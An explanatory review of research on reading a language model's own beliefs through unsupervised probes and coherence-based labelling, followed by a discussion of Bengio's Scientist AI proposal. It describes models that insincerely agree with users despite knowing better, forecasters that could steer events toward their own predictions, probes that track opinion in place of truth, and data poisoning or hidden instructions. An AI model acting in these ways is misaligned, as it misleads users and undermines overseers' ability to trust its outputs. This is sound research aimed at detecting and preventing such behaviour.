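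where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose a model sees many solutions to arithmetic problems, each labelled true or false, with one label missing. If the labels follow correctness, a model that recognises correct arithmetic can fill in the gap, but if they are random, it can't. Labelling everything "true" would also be perfectly predictable, just as answering 0 to everything made a model's votes unanimous. The second part of the score therefore penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as true.

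The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

With Llama 3 models, this method worked about as well as training on correct labels for checking school mathematics and for TruthfulQA. It beat training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about the same as one trained with production-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

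Internal coherence maximization failed on a task that the researchers had designed to be impossible. They asked Llama 70B which of two poems was better, and secretly counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the right answer. The results were no better than guessing, because nothing about judging poems suggests the sun. The method finds a concept that the model already connects with the question. When the question is whether a claim is true, that concept may be truth, but it could also be what most people would say, because labels based on popular opinion would also predict one another well and need not contradict one another.

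### When something stands out more than truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested many such methods on questions where another feature competes with truth. They used Llama 3.1 8B without post-training and had it judge claims without writing out any reasoning.

The first test used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. The researchers then added a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. A method that only followed the professor would score 50%. In other versions, they changed the punctuation or the tense of one solution.

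The methods included asking the model directly, contrast-consistent search, and a probe along the direction in which the paired activations vary most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA). Another was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples and those labeled examples go into the prompt for the next ones. In earlier work, this was about as accurate as internal coherence maximization and took much less compute. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on correct labels for the easier task of comparing two numbers.

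| What the researchers added | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement with one solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Changed punctuation in one solution | Stayed within 5 points |
| Changed tense in one solution | Stayed within 2 points |

If a method normally got 80% of the problems right but followed the professor on a third of them, its accuracy would fall to 70%. Part of the drop may reflect a real change in the model's belief, since the model had no evidence that the professor was right only half the time and could sensibly have been persuaded. Even a method that read the belief perfectly would then lose accuracy.

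That excuse doesn't apply to the second test, which used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement was labelled as true or false and as left- or right-leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. Every method produced labels that fitted leaning better than truth when the prompt was about political leaning, and nearly every method still did when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. The wording of the statements often gave away their leaning, but the model may not have known whether many of them were true, and no method can recover a belief that a model doesn't have.

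Canavan and colleagues also tried combining methods, but no combination was reliable across the tests. They trained one probe on the consistency loss together with the labelled number comparisons. They also combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting them either by their agreement with one another or by their accuracy on the easier task. On the political statements, only combinations of PCA probes produced labels that fitted truth better than political leaning. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed adjusting the activations to stop probes from picking up prominent but irrelevant features. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with a professor, accuracy hardly improved.

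A developer without an answer key would not notice such a failure, because the labels would be consistent and confident even though they tracked something other than truth.

### Does a model in character believe its lines?

A better method could find a model's own view only if the model kept a separate record of it. Role-play offers a way to check whether it does, because a model playing Charles Darwin will say things that it would otherwise deny. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 historical characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They wrote false claims that each character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

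They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its output so that the false statements averaged 0 and the true ones 1. They also had the model assert each claim, challenged it to see whether it would back down, and tested whether it relied on the claim when answering related questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. Character training instils a persona more thoroughly than fine-tuning on the persona's answers does. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad examples from one narrow area (here, medical advice) makes it express harmful views on many subjects.

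| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different claims from the other two rows. Its probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible, while its other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

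The fine-tuned models played their characters convincingly but seldom stood by the characters' mistakes. When a claim was true and the character would also have accepted it, the models defended it 65% of the time. They often withdrew a false claim while staying in character, so they had not just dropped the role. Prompting alone also changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's readings. Character training had a deeper effect, and character-trained models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

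Sturgeon and colleagues also found the direction in the activations that separates false claims the character would accept from those the character would reject. It was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). This is good evidence that the model represents a character's opinions separately from whatever the truth probe measures.

### What a truth probe can and cannot show

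An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change.

It also doesn't show that the probe will work on other kinds of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When the test included negated sentences, accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negations. The probe in the role-play study had a milder problem, with the characters' false beliefs still averaging 0.43 on its scale after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had added only 0.05 of that, so the probe had probably been responding to how plausible the claims sounded.

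Detecting insincere answers is harder still. In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) tried to detect when a model agreed with a user's false claim despite knowing better. They compared a probe's reading on a neutral question with its reading while the model explained its answer to the user. Given one insincere answer and one honest one, the gap between the readings identified the insincere one only 55% to 74% of the time across three models, each with at most 8 billion parameters.

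The most serious limit comes from the labels. People label statements true or false when the answer is settled, and on settled questions informed people also accept the truth. A probe trained on these labels could therefore have learned to detect informed opinion instead of truth. The role-play study can't rule this out, because it compares Darwin's views with modern ones, and a model that represented only his views and today's consensus would give the same results.

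### Questions on which the model knows better

Ordinary benchmarks barely distinguish the two readings, because most people are right about most of the questions. As with the planted bugs, a better test would use questions that most people get wrong in the same way but the model gets right. A probe that reads the model's own belief would then be right on nearly all of them, while a probe that reads majority opinion would be right on almost none.

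Researchers would again have to confirm separately that the model knows the answers, and they would use the known answers only to test the probe, not to fit it. A second set of questions, on subjects where people have no settled view, could do without known answers. On these, a probe that reads public opinion should stay near 0.5, while a probe that reads the belief of a model that knows more should be far from 0.5. This test wouldn't work if the model expected people to be confident and mistaken.

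Several experiments come close to the first test. Farquhar and colleagues ran unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA. The probes' accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with a standard prompt, but improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The model's beliefs about the world should not depend on that instruction, so with at least one of the two prompts, the probes detected something other than those beliefs.

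Wen and colleagues' result on the same benchmark is more encouraging, since Llama 3 70B did about as well with its own labels as with correct ones. Labels that reflected the misconceptions would have scored badly. But many published texts debunk these misconceptions, so the labels could have reflected informed opinion. The style of some answers may also have shown whether they were correct.

The closest match is another of Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which a model saw two blog posts and judged which one a man had written. Five people who tried the task were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with internal coherence maximization, the same as with correct labels, so the method had not just reproduced an ordinary reader's guesses. But the method could still have found what a crowd of readers would conclude. If readers' mistakes were independent, a majority vote among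 17 people who are each right 60% of the time would also be right 80% of the time. To rule this out, researchers could have many people judge each pair, then check the model's answers only on the pairs that most people get wrong.

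## Would marking text as "someone said this" separate fact from opinion?

Probes and consistency searches look for a model's belief after ordinary training has already mixed facts with reports. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep the two separate from the start. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain its data and give probabilities for statements without pursuing goals of its own. If someone writes a claim X, it is true that someone wrote X even if X is false. The developers would train the system on "someone wrote X" and have it work out the probability that X is true.

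### Two ways to record a sentence

Bengio (2025) called the step that rewrites the data a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Bengio and colleagues call it contextualization in their formal paper of July 2026. This step produces two kinds of record. A communication act states that a particular source said something, and includes details such as the date and place of publication. A factual observation states something about the world directly. Only measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs qualify as factual observations. Everything else is a communication act by default, including most claims in scientific papers.

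Factual wording is also used to state hypotheses. Whenever the system has to explain someone's claim X, it must consider "X is true" as a possible hidden cause, and it can add others, such as the author's motives. One component, the Explainer, proposes these hidden statements, and the main network, the Predictor, estimates the probability that each is true.

After training, the model should give the probability that X is true when a user asks about X in factual wording, and the probability that somebody says X when the user asks in the "someone said this" wording. An ordinary language model can also distinguish a forum from a textbook, but it has no wording reserved for questions about facts.

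### Three pages with one source

Suppose three web pages say that a town's bridge is Roman. Before reading them, the system gives the claim a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Authors who research the question are right 80% of the time, so each independent page multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Three independent pages would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But if two of the authors copied the third, only one page counts as evidence, and the probability is 0.50.

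Now suppose that four in five new pages copy an existing one, and the rest come from fresh research. The probability that the next page calls the bridge Roman is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.90

A laboratory then dates the foundations and gets a result that is 20 times more likely if the bridge is not Roman than if it is. The people who write new pages don't know about this result.

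| Evidence | Is the bridge Roman? | Will the next page say so? |
|---|---|---|
| Three pages, two of them copies | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The same pages and the laboratory result | 0.05 | 0.85 |

A system that only predicted text would need the second column. Scientist AI should be able to give both.

Marking the pages as "someone said this" doesn't reveal who copied whom. Suppose the system initially assigns equal probability to the last two authors having copied the first and to all three having worked independently. Their agreement raises the probability of copying to 0.75, which puts the claim's probability at 0.61. Identical wording would make copying even more likely and bring the claim's probability closer to 0.50. The system therefore needs good information about each source as well as the label.

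### What the accuracy argument proves

The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from all the records and a set of starting assumptions that favour short explanations. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates this posterior and takes no account of the effects of its answers. Their argument that it would also be accurate has four parts.

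| Part of the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Marked records give training a well-defined target | The definitions, if the marks are correct |
| Hidden facts make training favour explanation over imitation | Two empirical premises |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior | A partial proof that assumes enough data and computation, and a training objective with the posterior as its only minimum |
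| Confidence that the posterior doesn't support becomes rare | A proof that assumes the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions users ask |

The proof of the fourth part is short. With a margin of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. In either case the two numbers differ by more than 0.05, so such failures must be rare if training brings the Predictor within 0.05 of the posterior on nearly all questions. The result depends mostly on that assumption about training. It also doesn't rule out errors in the posterior itself. If the records lead the posterior to give a common misconception a probability of 0.99, a Predictor that answers 0.99 has succeeded by this standard.

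The proof of the third part covers statements that the data settle as true or false. The data usually don't settle whether a drug will harm a patient, but they do settle whether the posterior probability of harm is below 0.05, though finding out may take a great deal of computation. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that the system can also give reliable ranges for the probabilities of uncertain events.

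Whether the system would separate fact from opinion depends mainly on the second part and its two premises, which they support with informal arguments and say developers should test.

### Do facts explain reports better than opinions do?

The first premise is that facts explain reports more compactly than imitation does, just as one boiling point accounts for most statements about boiling water. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies this idea on a small scale, in unmarked text. Each training example joins two statements, and the experiments test whether a model can work out if the first is true and use that to predict the second better. This can help only if the truth of one statement is informative about the other. Krestnikov's models favoured right answers over scattered errors but not over a single false rule, so the premise looks safer when mistakes are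 independent.

Facts affect what people write by affecting what they believe. Once we know what chemists believe about a compound, also knowing its real properties helps us little in predicting what they will write. A hidden statement that meant "chemists accept this" could therefore predict their articles at least as well as one that meant "this is true". The system can represent both, but training might attach the words "X is true" to the statement about what chemists accept.

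Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words also have to fit measurements, deductions, translations and contradictions. A hidden statement with a different meaning would fit this wider set of records less well and would need a longer description. The reply is strong in chemistry, where a measurement can contradict what most chemists believe, but weaker in fields where nearly every record is of what someone said or wrote.

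### Factual wording in fields with few verified facts

The second premise is that the system will understand factual wording even in those fields, where it has seen few verified facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the system still needs some verified facts, mainly to learn how to express a property of the world. Users can then ask about people or politics in the same way. Having to consider "X is true" behind every claim would give the system practice with this wording in every field.

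The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether this would generalise well from the hard sciences to psychology or fail completely. Bengio answered that the system might lack confidence and so give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a fairly safe failure, but the system could also give the prevailing expert opinion with great confidence, and a user would have no sign that anything was wrong.

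When asked in the 2025 talk which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of the hidden statements would drift. He suggested checking that they mean what they would mean to a normal language model. This check could catch words that had lost their ordinary sense, but it might miss a confusion between truth and accepted opinion, because the normal model could share it.

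### Removing the reward for steering events

Marking text is meant to stop the system from imitating people, but a forecaster can also gain by influencing events, as in the example where a forecast caused a run on a bank and made the bank easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, in which the training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model must not depend on what happens, or might happen, because someone uses the model's predictions.

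The developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of past records. If it forecasts a bank failure and the forecast causes a run, it gets no training reward for the failure. The developers may add the failure to a later model's training data as an ordinary record. But they must not select the version whose published forecasts turned out most accurate, because that would reward influencing events to match the forecasts. The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about how its published forecasts affect events.

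The formal requirement is a symmetry. Training must treat a predictor and its counterpart alike under any swap of possible futures that changes neither the past nor the starting probabilities. In one example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that steers the number towards 5 has a mirror image that steers it towards −5, and training must not favour either. The exact posterior has the symmetry itself, so it can't steer towards 5. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to test whether a training process meets the requirement.

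A predictor could still steer events by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely to cause serious harm, because that would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages, and the harm occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

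They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The theorem limits the risk to the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Nobody has measured either number. One mistaken idea about what harms people could cause all 10,000 errors at once, so we can learn little about shared errors from a figure that assumes independent ones.

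### Objections and replies

Some sentences have no agreed truth value. Bengio and colleagues would record "torture is wrong" as something a person said. Philosophers with opposing views of ethics can all accept that record, but Bengio and colleagues don't promise the system would discover moral truths. Someone still has to decide which sentences make claims about the world. "Red is the best color" is easy to reclassify as a preference, but "this tax is unfair" mixes a value judgement with claims about who pays.

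When many sources share an error, the system is supposed to look for the explanation that best fits everything else it knows. If many people say the Earth is flat, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a better explanation is that they are a group with a false belief. He expects the system to be less likely than current models to repeat prejudices that most people hold. This approach works if other evidence conflicts with the error, as the laboratory result did for the bridge. Without that result or any sign of copying, a system that treated ten pages as independent would give the Roman claim a probability above 0.999. Marking the pages would not help, because the system can't use reports alone to tell a fact from a mistake that all the reporters share.

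Someone could also plant false records. Under the proposal, a planted article is evidence only that a source published it, and the system would weigh the possibility that the source wants to mislead readers against the possibility that the article is true. The same marking should give some protection against hidden instructions in a web page, since the system would treat them as text somebody wrote, not as commands. But Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data to produce a particular effect, and they acknowledge that an attacker might target the marking step. A falsehood recorded as a fact would do far more damage than one recorded as a claim. Bengio is fairly sure that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts would make little difference, which is plausible if the errors are scattered.

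Selective reporting of true evidence is harder to detect because every record would be correct. The formal model includes variables that represent which statements end up in the data, so the system could in principle account for this, but it would need some evidence of how the selection happened.

The network may also have beliefs it can't put into words. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to state its hidden causes in ordinary language and that their probabilities have to be consistent, so training penalises an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. But they say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting what a model knows. In the talk, Bengio described the expected guarantee as one-sided. With enough data and computation, users could trust the system when it was highly confident, but it might still withhold something it knows.

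Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility theorems also apply to systems like Scientist AI. The formal paper on Scientist AI doesn't discuss these theorems, although Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. The theorem about evaluators who make predictable mistakes seems less of a problem here because nobody grades the system's answers about unverified claims. It could still be a problem if the verified facts contained predictable mistakes, for example from a badly calibrated instrument.

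The other theorem concerns training that favors neither honest models nor evaluation simulators. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with a single minimum, which also fixes the answers to questions that no record settles, so it would distinguish between the two. The 2025 proposal names existing methods that have such a minimum in theory, but no one has shown that a large system trained with limited computation would get close enough to it. Even if one did, "X is true" would still have to keep its intended meaning, which the theorems assume.

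### The missing experiment

A search found no experiments that trained a model on text marked this way. The formal paper reports no training results and describes contextualization as a list of requirements, not a finished algorithm.

Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch on marked text and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would fine-tune a larger existing model and track its scores on tests of deception. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would not cover it. His team has already found that most open-weight models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell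 whether the new training reduces a model's abilities.

Either comparison would test the second premise directly only if the researchers also withheld some verified facts. They could remove all measurements in one field, such as nutrition, from the training data but keep what people have written about it. After training, they would ask the model about the missing measurements in both wordings, concentrating on cases where the measurements contradict common opinion. If the answers in factual wording matched the measurements, the model would have extended the distinction between the wordings to a field where it had seen no verified facts. If they matched common opinion, the model would be giving the same answers in both wordings.
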